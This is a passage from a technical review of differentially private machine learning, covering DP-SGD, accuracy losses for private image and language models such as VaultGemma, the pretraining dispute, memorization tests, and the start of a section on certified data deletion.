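That reassurance comes from small networks. The verified program handles only a simple type of ReLU network, and the CIFAR-10 example had a standard accuracy of just 57.7 percent. Computing that network's limits took 19 hours, but this is done only once per network, and certifying each answer then takes about 8 milliseconds. The proof also assumes that the network's calculations are exact, although real networks round their numbers.

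Rounding matters more for LipNeXt because its 16-bit format keeps only two or three significant digits. Brau and colleagues warn that its guarantee depends on the arithmetic throughout the process, not just in the final check. If rounding let each of 32 layers stretch a change by 0.4 percent, the whole network could stretch it by nearly 14 percent, and the true radii would be about 12 percent smaller than stated.

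## How much accuracy do image models lose when trained privately?

Training with differential privacy protects the people in the training data but makes the model less accurate. On CIFAR-10, at an epsilon of 8, the best private network trained without outside photographs is about 9 points less accurate than an ordinary one, and the gap grows to about 22 points at an epsilon of 1. Pretraining on public photographs removes most of that loss for pictures of everyday objects, but it helps less reliably with medical scans, which are much more sensitive.

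### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training draws a batch of images and computes each image's gradient, which measures how a small change to each weight would affect the error on that image. It then shifts the weights to reduce the average error. DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues brought to deep networks in 2016, adds clipping and noise. For example, suppose a model has two weights, both equal to 1, and trains on a batch of four images with a clipping limit of 1 and a noise level of 1.

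1. Compute each image's gradient separately. Suppose they are (3, 4), (0.3, 0.4), (−0.6, 0) and (0, −2), with lengths of 5, 0.5, 0.6 and 2.
2. Shrink any gradient longer than 1 to a length of 1. The first becomes (0.6, 0.8) and the last becomes (0, −1).
3. Add the four together, which gives (0.3, 0.2).
4. Draw a random number for each weight from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, say 0.9 and −0.7, and add them. The noisy sum is (1.2, −0.5).
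5. Divide by four to get (0.3, −0.125), and subtract a tenth of that from the weights, which become 0.97 and 1.0125.
6. Charge the step to the privacy budget.

Without the noise, both weights would have fallen. The noise pushed the second one the wrong way.

Clipping guarantees that adding or removing one image changes the sum by at most 1, so noise of about that size can hide the change. It also distorts the sum, because the first image's gradient was ten times as long as the second's and is now only twice as long. A higher limit would distort less but require more noise. De and colleagues note that many limits work about equally well if they are small, which suggests the noise does more harm than the clipping.

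### The privacy budget and the size of the batch

The privacy accountant combines the privacy loss from each step into a total epsilon. Suppose one step has an epsilon of 1 for any record in the batch, and each record has a 1 percent chance of being drawn. Because the record is probably absent, the step's epsilon for the whole dataset is only ln(1 + 0.01 × (e − 1)), or about 0.017. Adding this up over 1,000 steps gives 17. But what an attacker learns varies randomly from step to step and partly cancels out, so a standard theorem lowers the total to about 2.9, though it adds 1 in 100,000 to delta. Accountants designed for the specific kind of noise in DP-SGD give even tighter totals.

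Developers usually choose epsilon first. For a fixed epsilon, more training steps require more noise in each step, which limits how long developers can usefully train. With batches of 4,096 images and an epsilon of 8, De and colleagues got their best results on CIFAR-10 with about 2,500 steps, and training for longer lowered accuracy.

Large batches help because DP-SGD adds noise only once per batch. If the batch in the example held 100 copies of each image, the clipped gradients would add up to (30, 20), and the same noise would change this to (30.9, 19.3). The average would be almost exactly right. Larger batches also include each record more often, so the accountant requires more noise, but the noise grows more slowly than the batch size.

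Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor measured the effect of batch size on private CIFAR-10 training at an epsilon of 4 in *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (2026). Increasing the batch from 256 to 4,096 images raised the required noise level from 0.88 to 2.49, but reduced the noise in the averaged gradient by a factor of almost six. The gradient also grew, so the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 0.06 to 1.75. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, the ratio reached only 0.20.

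Large batches take more computing time. De and colleagues found that beyond a certain size, doubling the batch also doubles the number of passes through the data needed for the best result. Memory is less of an obstacle, because a program can process a large batch in pieces and update the weights only after the last piece, as Google Research did on ImageNet.

### CIFAR-10 without outside photographs

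Abadi and colleagues used public data for their CIFAR-10 result, so the series of results without public data starts later. In 2021, Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh got the best results by using a ScatterNet, a fixed set of mathematical filters that respond to edges and textures, instead of learning visual features. They trained only a small classifier on the ScatterNet's output. The classifier reached 60.3 percent accuracy at an epsilon of 1 and 69.3 percent at 3. By early 2022, the record for an epsilon near 8 was 71.7 percent, from a network with just nine layers.

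Researchers kept their networks small, and many concluded that large ones would perform poorly with DP-SGD, because the method adds a random number to the gradient for every weight. The noise therefore grows with the number of weights. With a million weights and a noise level of 1, it has a length of about 1,000, while each image's clipped gradient has a length of at most 1.

De and colleagues trained a 40-layer network to 81.4 percent accuracy at an epsilon of 8. They added five techniques one at a time and measured accuracy on images held out from the training set.

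| Technique | What it does | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Plain DP-SGD with batches of 256 | 50.8 |
| Group normalisation | Rescales the numbers inside the network separately for each image | 66.3 |
| Larger batches | Uses 4,096 images per step | 70.0 |
| Weight standardisation | Rescales the weights of each filter | 71.2 |
| Augmentation multiplicity | Averages the gradients of 16 altered copies of each image | 78.4 |
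| Parameter averaging | Uses a running average of the weights from successive steps | 79.7 |

The largest gain came from replacing batch normalisation, which DP-SGD can't use, with group normalisation. Most image networks at the time used batch normalisation, which rescales each image's activations using averages over the whole batch. One image can therefore alter every other image's gradient, so clipping each gradient no longer limits that image's influence. Group normalisation avoids this by rescaling each image using only its own activations.

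The next largest gain came from the altered copies. Developers routinely crop or flip training images at random, but with DP-SGD, using one altered copy per image made accuracy worse. De and colleagues averaged the gradients of all 16 copies of an image before clipping, so each image still contributed one clipped gradient and the privacy guarantee stayed the same. Averaging the weights doesn't weaken the guarantee either, because the privacy analysis already allows for an attacker who sees the weights after every step. The size of each gain depends partly on the order in which the researchers added the techniques.

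The old belief still partly holds when epsilon is small. At an epsilon of 1, De and colleagues' 16-layer network did slightly better than their 40-layer one, and Tramèr and Boneh's fixed filters beat both. But the filters can't adapt to the data, and even without privacy they reach only 71 to 74 percent accuracy.

In *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes*, Tang, Panda and colleagues (2023) first trained a network on abstract patterns from an untrained image generator, so this step used no real photographs. They then used a small part of the privacy budget to train the last layer, which has few weights and so receives little noise, and the rest to train the whole network.

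| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 2 | Epsilon 4 | Epsilon 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed filters (2021) | 60.3 | 67.2 | not given | not given |
| Large networks with five techniques (2022) | 56.8 | 65.9 | 73.5 | 81.4 |
| Pretraining on synthetic patterns (2023) | 72.3 | 77.3 | 81.9 | 85.3 |

A good starting point matters more in private training than in ordinary training. In an early test, the patterns raised accuracy by 2.7 points without noise and by 12.5 points with the noise needed for an epsilon of 1.

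Mokhtari and colleagues still describe this method as the state of the art for CIFAR-10 without public data. A network of the same design trained without privacy scores above 94 percent, so the private one makes about two and a half times as many errors at an epsilon of 8. Tang and colleagues report a gap of only about 6 points, but they also clipped the gradients in their comparison model, which lowered its accuracy.

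Progress since 2023 is hard to find. Shanmugam and colleagues use the fact that most of the signal lies in a few directions to remove some of the noise from each update. In one test they beat plain DP-SGD, a weak baseline, by 20.9 percent. But their best CIFAR-10 accuracy at an epsilon of 4 is 50.3 percent, more than 20 points below De and colleagues' result from four years earlier.

### ImageNet from scratch

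Losses are much larger on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. In early 2022, the best private accuracy without outside data was 6.9 percent, at an epsilon of 13.2. De and colleagues raised it to 32.4 percent at an epsilon of 8. An ordinary ResNet-50 like theirs, trained without privacy, reaches about 76 percent, more than 40 points higher.

In 2023, Tom Sander and colleagues reached 39.2 percent accuracy at the same epsilon by using small runs to predict good settings for large ones. The final run took four days on 32 data-centre graphics cards. Tang and colleagues then reached 39.4 percent by training only the last layer of a network that had already learned from synthetic patterns. This took about five hours on one card.

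Nobody has clearly beaten these results. In *DP-MicroAdam*, Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers (2025) reached 38.1 percent with a method that updates only the weights with the largest gradients and needs little tuning, but they still cite 39.2 percent as the record. Shanmugam and colleagues, who reached 27.3 percent, instead credit *DiSK* (2024) with the best result. *DiSK* reduces noise by combining each new gradient with a prediction from earlier ones, which takes up to twice as much computation. But its claim to the record rests on a comparison with De and colleagues' 32.4 percent, not the higher 39.2 percent.

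### The dispute over public pretraining

De and colleagues also pretrained a network on ImageNet without privacy, then trained it privately on CIFAR-10. At an epsilon of 1, its accuracy was 94.7 percent, compared with 56.8 percent for a network trained privately from scratch. At an epsilon of 8, it was 96.7 percent, compared with 81.4 percent. The pretrained network could already recognise shapes and textures, so it had much less to learn during private training. Other researchers have since reached 99 percent at an epsilon of 1 with larger pretrained models. On ImageNet, pretraining on billions of images cut the accuracy loss to 1.8 percentage points.

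Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini criticised this approach in a 2024 position paper. They question whether public data is harmless, because people may consider a photograph sensitive even if anyone can download it, and a model can memorise it during pretraining. Its developer may then call the model private, although the guarantee doesn't cover the people in those photographs. The researchers also question whether the results apply to sensitive data, because the public images in these tests resemble the private ones, while a hospital's scans may resemble hardly any images on the web.

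De and colleagues acknowledged the first concern in 2022, warning that pretraining may add privacy risks if the public data contains sensitive material. The guarantee still holds for the private records, so a developer can answer the objection by stating exactly whom the guarantee covers. A developer can also pretrain on images that show no people, as Tang and colleagues did. At an epsilon of 1, their method gained about 15 points over training from scratch, while ImageNet pretraining gained 38, so avoiding real photographs gives up more than half of the benefit.

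The second concern can be tested. Tramèr and Kamath joined Mokhtari and colleagues in running the tests.

### Chest X-rays and retinas

They used CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays labelled for five conditions, and EyePACS, which has 35,126 training photographs of retinas graded for damage from diabetes. They scored each model by AUC, the percentage chance that it ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it. Random guessing scores 50 and a perfect model scores 100.

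The models included fixed filters, a Wide-ResNet like De and colleagues', and CLIP, which was trained to match web images to captions. The table lists AUC at epsilon 1, at epsilon 8 and without privacy.

| Model | Public data | CheXpert | EyePACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed filters and a small network | None | 78.2 / 79.7 / 80.7 | 63.7 / 67.4 / 69.3 |
| Wide-ResNet from scratch | None | 76.9 / 78.7 / 87.3 | 55.5 / 57.7 / 62.0 |
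| Wide-ResNet, last layer only | Synthetic patterns | 76.8 / 77.3 / 77.5 | 61.6 / 64.0 / 67.7 |
| Wide-ResNet, all layers | ImageNet | 78.5 / 82.6 / 87.6 | 69.3 / 80.8 / 83.6 |
| Large CLIP model with two new layers | Web images | 80.6 / 82.3 / 82.3 | 65.5 / 72.3 / 73.4 |

On chest X-rays at an epsilon of 1, pretraining the Wide-ResNet on ImageNet added only 1.6 points over training from scratch, and the network barely beat the fixed filters from 2021. On retinal images, the same pretraining added 14 points at an epsilon of 1 and 23 at an epsilon of 8, even though ImageNet consists of everyday photographs. The best public data also differed, with CLIP ahead on chest X-rays at an epsilon of 1 and the ImageNet network well ahead on retinal images. Without private training, CLIP scored 59.1 on CheXpert (chest X-rays) and 50.7 on EyePACS (retinal images), little better than guessing, although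 it is highly accurate on CIFAR-10.

In the matched comparison, private training lowers the ImageNet network's score on CheXpert by 9.2 points at an epsilon of 1 and by 5.0 points at an epsilon of 8. On EyePACS, the losses at the same epsilons are 14.3 and 2.8 points. The large CLIP model loses nothing on CheXpert at an epsilon of 8, but only because it is weak on X-rays even without private training. The best non-private models score 93.7 on CheXpert and 95.1 on EyePACS.

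Mokhtari and colleagues also repeated De and colleagues' five techniques, in the same order, at an epsilon of 3. Normalisation usually helped. With fixed filters and a small network, it raised the EyePACS score from 57.1 to 66.4, while the other four techniques together added only 0.3 points. Larger batches improved most of the CheXpert models but not the EyePACS ones, probably because EyePACS is so much smaller that the models took too few training steps. Training on altered copies of each image generally helped on CheXpert and hurt on EyePACS, and averaging the weights helped only sometimes. Mokhtari and colleagues conclude that progress on CIFAR-10 does not transfer to medical images.

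That conclusion may be too strong. They gave every model 20 passes through the data and made at most eight altered copies per image, while De and colleagues used up to 32 on CIFAR-10. Leonard Berrada, De and others had already reached 86.3 on CheXpert at an epsilon of 1, and 89.2 at an epsilon of 8, after pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet. Both scores are much higher than any private model's in the table, and the second is only 4.5 points below the best ordinary model's. Private training can therefore work well on chest X-rays, but developers can't assume that a recipe tuned on CIFAR-10 will work on them too.

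*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) tested networks on five collections of chest X-rays. Networks that started from random weights scored between 50 and 57 at every epsilon up to 9, while those pretrained on ImageNet scored between 59 and 79. Pretraining on everyday photographs clearly helped, but as the title states, the kind of images used for pretraining matters more than the training objective, which supports the critics' point about unrepresentative data. The scores also depend heavily on the set-up. On CheXpert at an epsilon of 1, the network that started from random weights scored 52.9, while Mokhtari and colleagues' equivalent scored 76.9.

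### Private images with public labels

*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, July 2026) reported 82.96 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 1, without pretraining. This is 26 points above De and colleagues' result, which the paper uses for comparison, and about 11 points above Tang and colleagues' result, which it leaves out. At an epsilon of 8, the network reached 88.6 percent, compared with 92.4 percent when trained without privacy.

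The guarantee is weaker because it covers only the images. DP-SGD protects the whole record, both image and label, while Rao and colleagues treat every label as public. In the hospital example, the label is the diagnosis, so an attacker could learn that a record in the training data has the label "enlarged heart". The guarantee would limit only what he could learn about the scan. Rao and colleagues intend the method for cases where the labels are already public, and they call DP-SGD's protection "strictly stronger".

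Their method adds noise to the network's answers instead of its gradients. For each training image, the network outputs a probability for every class. The program uses these probabilities to define a Dirichlet distribution and replaces them with a random draw from it. It then calculates the error from the draw and the true label, and trains as usual. Because no gradients need clipping, a pass through CIFAR-10 takes about half as long as with DP-SGD.

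Even the weaker guarantee may not hold, because its proof appears to have a gap. The proof assumes that the program calculates each update from the noisy probabilities without using the images again, but the gradients also depend on the images. In a network with a single layer, the gradient for each weight is an error term multiplied by the brightness of a pixel. The noise changes only the error term, so an update based on one image contains a scaled copy of that image. Larger networks and batches make the image harder to recover, but the proof does not limit how much of it remains.

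Rao and colleagues also used batch normalisation, which means each image can affect the probabilities for others in its batch, but their proof treats each image's probabilities separately. Unless they can repair the proof, their 82.96 percent accuracy does not come with a provable privacy guarantee.

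## How far behind are privately trained language models?

The largest openly released language model trained privately from scratch, Google's VaultGemma, performs about as well as an ordinary model from 2019, and worse on some tests. The gap is much smaller when developers use private training only to adapt an existing model to sensitive text, but the guarantee then covers only that text. Either way, private training makes it hardest to learn facts that appear in few records.

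### Scaling laws for private training

Developers use scaling laws, formulas fitted to many smaller training runs, to predict the loss of an expensive run before starting it. Loss measures how badly a model guesses missing text, so lower is better. A common rule for ordinary models is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. This rule fails for DP-SGD because the added noise changes how much is gained from larger models, larger batches and more training steps.

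McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, measured these effects. Their central quantity is

noise-batch ratio = noise level / batch size,

which is the amount of noise left in each weight's gradient after averaging over the batch. A noise level of 1 with batches of 1,000 gives the same ratio as a noise level of 4 with batches of 4,000, so the two runs should learn about equally well, although their epsilons differ. McKenna and colleagues therefore only had to measure how the loss depends on the ratio, the model's size and the number of steps. A privacy accountant can then work out which ratio a given epsilon requires.

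They trained BERT models, which learn by filling in hidden words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. They used 18 noise-batch ratios, each half the one before, and also trained without noise. Each run lasted up to 128,000 steps. To predict longer runs, they fitted the curve

L = E + A / T^α,

where L is the loss, T is the number of steps, and E is the level that the loss approaches but never reaches. A and α set how quickly it gets there.

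To use the results, a developer sets budgets for computing power, epsilon, and the number of people who contribute data. A program lists the combinations of model size, batch size and steps that use up the computing power. For each combination, it calculates the noise-batch ratio that epsilon requires and looks up the predicted loss. The developer then chooses the combination with the lowest predicted loss.

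### A worked allocation

Suppose 100 million people contribute text in sequences of 512 tokens, and epsilon is 1. The best configuration that McKenna and colleagues list has 130 million parameters and takes 58,000 steps with batches of 220,000 sequences. The standard estimate of the computation is

6 × parameters × batch size × sequence length × steps,

or about 5 × 10²¹ operations. The model processes 6.5 trillion tokens, roughly 50,000 per parameter. Under the 20-token rule, the same computing power would go to an ordinary model with about 6.6 billion parameters, which is 50 times as large.

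The predicted loss is 2.26, and more computation would barely reduce it. The table gives the loss at which extra computation stops helping, for different numbers of people and values of epsilon.

| People | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 4 | Epsilon 16 | Epsilon 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 | 2.82 |
| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 | 1.66 |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 | 1.23 |

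Over most of this range, having ten times as many people lowers the loss about as much as making epsilon 16 times as large. A developer who can collect data from more people can therefore lower the loss without weakening the guarantee, but will need more computing power to do so. The exact point where more computation stops helping is uncertain. For 100 million people and an epsilon of 1, McKenna and colleagues elsewhere put it at around 10²⁰ operations, about a fiftieth of the figure above. The two estimates probably differ because the loss barely changes between them.

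The best private model is typically at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary model for the same computing power. In one test, a well-chosen configuration matched the best of three fixed configurations with a fifth of the computation, and matched the configuration that ordinary scaling laws would suggest with less than a hundredth. Even at an epsilon as loose as 1,000, which offers no meaningful protection against an attacker who wants to know whether a record was in the data, the best number of tokens per parameter still behaved more as it does at an epsilon of 1 than as it does without privacy.

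The predictions for large batches are extrapolations, because McKenna and colleagues trained with batches of only 1,024 sequences and made less than one pass through their data. When they varied the batch size but kept the ratio fixed, smaller batches sometimes gave a lower loss, which they could not fully explain. The worked allocation also uses each person's data about 128 times, and the method assumes new text every time. The true loss would probably be higher if each person had only one sequence.

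### VaultGemma

Google used a refined version of these scaling laws to plan VaultGemma, which has one billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model was trained on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as Gemma 2, one of Google's ordinary open models. Training used 2,048 of Google's AI chips and took 100,000 steps, with an average of about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step. That comes to about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes through the data. The final loss was within 1 percent of the prediction.

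The batches had to be so large to keep the noise much smaller than the gradient. The noise level was 0.61, so the noise-batch ratio was about 1.2 in a million. Across a billion weights, this adds up to noise with a length of about 0.04, while the averaged gradient can have a length of at most 1. With batches of 1,000 sequences and the same noise level, the noise would have had a length of about 19.

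VaultGemma's guarantee is an epsilon of at most 2 for each sequence, with a delta of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google drew its batches at random, as the privacy proof requires, so the result avoids the shuffling error that affects many earlier ones. The delta is loose by the usual standard, which is to set it far below one divided by the number of sequences. Thirteen trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so VaultGemma's delta is slightly above that fraction. The same run also satisfies a smaller delta with a somewhat larger epsilon, which makes the loose delta less of a concern.

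### Is it really five years behind?

In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) compare its usefulness to that of ordinary models from "roughly 5 years ago". Their example is the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The table gives scores in percent, along with the scores expected from random guessing.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Gemma 3 1B | Guessing |
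|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 6.0 | 39.8 | 0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 51.1 | 71.3 | 25 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 61.8 | 68.8 | 50 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 68.0 | 70.5 | 77.4 | 50 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 39.1 | 47.9 | 61.0 | 25 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 26.5 | 39.8 | 38.3 | 25 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | not given | 49.3 | 33 |

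VaultGemma clearly beats GPT-2 only on TriviaQA. The two are almost equal on ARC-Easy and BoolQ, but the BoolQ result means little because always answering "yes" scores about 62 percent. VaultGemma is 2.5 points behind on PIQA and almost 9 points behind on HellaSwag. That last comparison may not be exact, because the technical report lists no worked examples in the prompt, while the model card, Google's *vaultgemma 1b*, lists ten.

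On ARC-Challenge, VaultGemma scores barely above chance. GPT-2's score looks wrong because it is higher than Gemma 3's, even though GPT-2 is 20 points behind Gemma 3 on the easier version of the test. Excluding that result, VaultGemma scores higher than GPT-2 in one comparison, lower in two and about the same in two. GPT-2 was about six years old when VaultGemma appeared, so "five years" slightly understates the gap. VaultGemma also had advantages over GPT-2, including a more modern design and far more training data, although GPT-2 had 50 percent more parameters.

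On HellaSwag, VaultGemma scores 22 points lower than Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size. On TriviaQA, it scores 28.5 points lower and answers less than a third as many questions correctly. Private training may not account for all of the difference, because Gemma 3 is newer and was trained with a different recipe. Training VaultGemma without clipping or noise would provide a matched baseline, but Google reports no such run.

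No open model larger than VaultGemma appears to have been trained privately from scratch since its release. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) still uses VaultGemma as its example of private pretraining. One obstacle is the amount of computation needed to find good settings for a large model. Developers of ordinary models often tune the learning rate on a narrow network and transfer it to a wide one. In *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) show that the usual transfer rule fails with privacy noise. If every layer becomes four times as wide, the noise in an update becomes about twice as strong relative to the signal. They correct for this by adding extra noise to the small network, so that both networks have the same ratio of noise to signal in every layer. In tests on models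 including GPT-2, the transferred learning rates matched or outperformed individually tuned ones.

### What counts as one record of text

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, but sensitive information can be longer or shorter than that. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. A 10,000-token medical history would fill about ten sequences, each with an epsilon of 2. The simplest bound for the whole history adds these up to an epsilon of 20, which guarantees almost no privacy.

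Repetition has the same effect. Google sampled some documents up to seven times, and Sinha and colleagues state that repeated sequences count as separate units. Two copies raise the cap to an epsilon of 4, and seven copies to 14. An attacker who starts out 50 percent sure that the text was in the data could become 98 percent sure with two copies and practically certain with seven. These are worst cases, and a more careful calculation would give lower values, but the stated epsilon of 2 doesn't apply to the repeated text as a whole.

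The guarantee is strong for text that appears in only one sequence. If a model trained without a certain passage would have a one-in-a-billion chance of reproducing it, training on the passage can raise that chance to at most about 7.5 in a billion. Sinha and McKenna say that VaultGemma "essentially does not know" a fact found in a single sequence, but can generally provide facts found in many. They recommend protecting all of a person's text as one unit when it is clear who wrote what. That would be harder for web pages, where one person's details may appear in text written by many others.

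### Does VaultGemma memorize?

Google tested VaultGemma for memorization by giving it 50 tokens from a training document and checking whether it produced the next 50. In about a million samples, it never reproduced the text, either exactly or with up to 10 percent changed. All of Google's ordinary Gemma models reproduced some of their training text.

*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, a 2026 workshop paper by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, found much more memorization. The researchers tested 14,460 passages that a model was likely to memorize. Each appeared at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text, and its first half had only one continuation there. VaultGemma produced exact completions for 7.6 percent of the passages, compared with 10.7 percent for Llama 3.2 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and 10.9 percent for Gemma 2 2B, which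 is twice as large but was trained on the same data as VaultGemma. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8 percent.

As Diwan and colleagues acknowledge, this does not contradict the guarantee, because they selected text that repeats. In one example, VaultGemma completed the second half of a SHA-1 hash, an effectively random string of characters. If the hash had been in only one training sequence, the guarantee would make this result almost impossible. But epsilon and delta both grow with every copy, and by the simple bound, the guarantee no longer rules out the result once there are around a dozen copies. To contradict the guarantee, VaultGemma would have to reproduce a passage that was in only one training sequence far more often than a model trained without that passage. Outsiders can't test this, because Google has not released the training data.

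Diwan and colleagues also asked the model for the contact details of people with common first names. In 2 of 200 attempts, it produced details that they could match to a real person. They could not tell whether these came from memorized text, and they did not run the same test on an ordinary model, so the result provides little evidence about private training. The results for repeated passages are more informative and suggest that private training reduced memorization of such text by only about 30 percent. Developers who want stronger protection would have to remove duplicates first.

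### Fine-tuning a public model

Most private training of language models starts with a model already trained without privacy, which the developer then fine-tunes on sensitive text with DP-SGD. Sinha's 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, defines the goal as stopping attackers from extracting the fine-tuning data. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete* (2026) applies the method to a code-suggestion tool. As with pretrained image models, this method does not protect the original training data.

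Two approaches from 2021 made this practical. Da Yu and colleagues froze the original weights and trained only small added modules, so the noise affected far fewer numbers. One version uses LoRA, which adds a pair of narrow matrices to a layer. Xuechen Li and colleagues instead updated the whole model and saved memory by calculating the length of each example's gradient without storing the gradient.

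The gap was already small on MNLI, a common test in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At an epsilon of 6.7, Yu and colleagues reached 87.8 percent accuracy with RoBERTa-Large, compared with 90.2 percent without privacy. The smaller RoBERTa-Base reached 83.5 percent.

*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an even smaller gap. The method briefly fine-tunes RoBERTa-Base and records how the weights move. It then identifies the 32 or 64 main directions of movement and restricts private training to them, so the noise affects dozens of numbers instead of 125 million. The table gives accuracy in percent at an epsilon of 4.

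| Task | No privacy | Private LoRA | Main result | Noise in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 95.1 | 88.8 | 93.2 | 78.9 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 94.2 | 88.9 | 93.5 | 86.0 |
| Questions and answers (QNLI) | 92.5 | 80.5 | 92.1 | 65.7 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 87.8 | 43.3 | 86.8 | 35.8 |

The main result appears to depend on finding the directions without noise. Directions found this way from the private data can reveal information about it, and the guarantee doesn't cover that leak. When Zheng and colleagues added noise to both stages, accuracy on MNLI fell almost to the 33 percent expected from guessing. Developers can avoid this leak by finding the directions on a different, public dataset. Private training on short film reviews, using directions found on long ones, reached about 90 percent accuracy, and the reverse reached about 91 percent. These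 results are 3 to 5 points below ordinary fine-tuning.

The LoRA column also makes the older method look worse than it is. It shows 43.3 percent on MNLI, while Yu and colleagues scored about 40 points higher with the same model, although they used a looser epsilon. Zheng and colleagues used batches of only 32 examples, far too few for DP-SGD to work well.

*DP-SelFT* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes only some of a model's layers. To choose them without examining the private data repeatedly, it uses sample texts, such as film reviews, generated by a commercial model. Each private record counts as a vote for the sample most similar to it, and the program adds noise to the vote counts. It then uses the samples with the highest noisy counts to test which layers still learn well under the worst noise of the expected strength. Choosing layers this way uses an epsilon of only 0.3, leaving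 the rest of the privacy budget for fine-tuning.

Sha and colleagues trained models on 1,024 private records with an epsilon of 1. RoBERTa-Large reached 94.2 percent accuracy on short film reviews and 77.0 percent on MNLI, while the smaller OPT-350M reached only 40.2 percent on MNLI. Their method of choosing layers raised average accuracy across four tasks by 0.4 to 2.4 points over the best alternative. They used too little data for a fair comparison with the 2021 results, and neither of the 2026 papers shows a clear improvement on those results.

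### Privacy and made-up facts

Classification is an easy test for private fine-tuning, because the model already understands the language and only has to learn a few labels, each with many examples. Learning new facts is harder. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether private training makes models state more falsehoods.

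The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters whose training data ends in 2020, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI topics and 231 on science, none of which existed in 2020. The fine-tuned model then wrote an article for each of these newer titles. A second language model split its text into claims and checked them against the real article. The table gives the percentage of claims that the real article supported.

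| GPT-J version | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned on older articles only | 30.3 | 52.6 |
| Fine-tuned with epsilon 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Fine-tuned with epsilon 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |

The version fine-tuned on older articles is the best baseline because it had learned the right format but had not seen the new facts. On the AI articles, ordinary fine-tuning added 7.4 points to this baseline, while private fine-tuning added 3.5 points at an epsilon of 16 and 1.3 points at 8. On the science articles, private fine-tuning added about 1 point at either epsilon, compared with 3.5 without privacy. Privacy removed between half and four-fifths of the improvement, though these fractions are rough because each average has a margin of error of about four points. The private models were not clearly less truthful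 than the original GPT-J. They had learned few of the new facts, but they still wrote full articles and filled the gaps with false claims.

Five graduate students checked a sample of the AI articles by hand. In the half with better automatic scores, they gave the claims an average truth score of 0.51 when the model was trained without privacy and 0.43 when it was trained with an epsilon of 16. The private models often predicted the science articles better than the ordinary model did while getting more facts wrong, so a developer who relied on the usual measure of text prediction could miss the problem.

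Ramesh and colleagues suggest that noise spreads a model's probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. They found this spreading in the private models. In a toy model that learns only which word follows which, more noise led to more false statements. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably harm GPT-J's recall of facts it had already learned.

VaultGemma was further behind. On the science topics, the real articles supported 39.5 percent of its claims, compared with 50.4 percent for Gemma 3 and 39.1 percent for GPT-2. VaultGemma's training data probably included those articles, while GPT-2 came out before they were published. On older Wikipedia topics, VaultGemma scored 22.0 percent, compared with 26.6 percent for Gemma 3 and 17.6 percent for GPT-2.

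Ramesh and colleagues measured how often a fact must appear before a model learns it. They invented facts about the capitals of fictional places and trained a small GPT-2 on them for 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At an epsilon of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at an epsilon of 13 or below, the model learned none. They conclude that models with meaningful privacy guarantees will probably fail to learn most facts in sensitive data.

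The thresholds may not apply to larger datasets. The invented facts totaled only 580 statements per pass, and McKenna and colleagues found that private training depends strongly on the amount of data. VaultGemma, trained on billions of sequences, correctly answered 11 percent of TriviaQA's questions at an epsilon of 2. A hospital fine-tuning a model on a few thousand patient records would be much closer to the small experiment. It could probably teach the model to sort the records into common categories, but not the details of a rare case, and the model might invent those details when asked. Ramesh and colleagues did not test whether further training could teach a private model to answer "I don't know" when it hasn't learned a fact.

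## What does it cost to prove that training data has been deleted?

Proving deletion mainly takes computing power, because full retraining already gives a perfect guarantee and loses only the accuracy that the missing data provided. In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) retrained a model without 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and accuracy fell only from 93.2 to 93.0 percent. Faster methods work well for simple models and for data used only in fine-tuning. For neural networks trained from scratch on harder tasks, the methods tested so far either lose a lot of accuracy, save little computation or rely on an unproven assumption.

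### Splitting the data into shards

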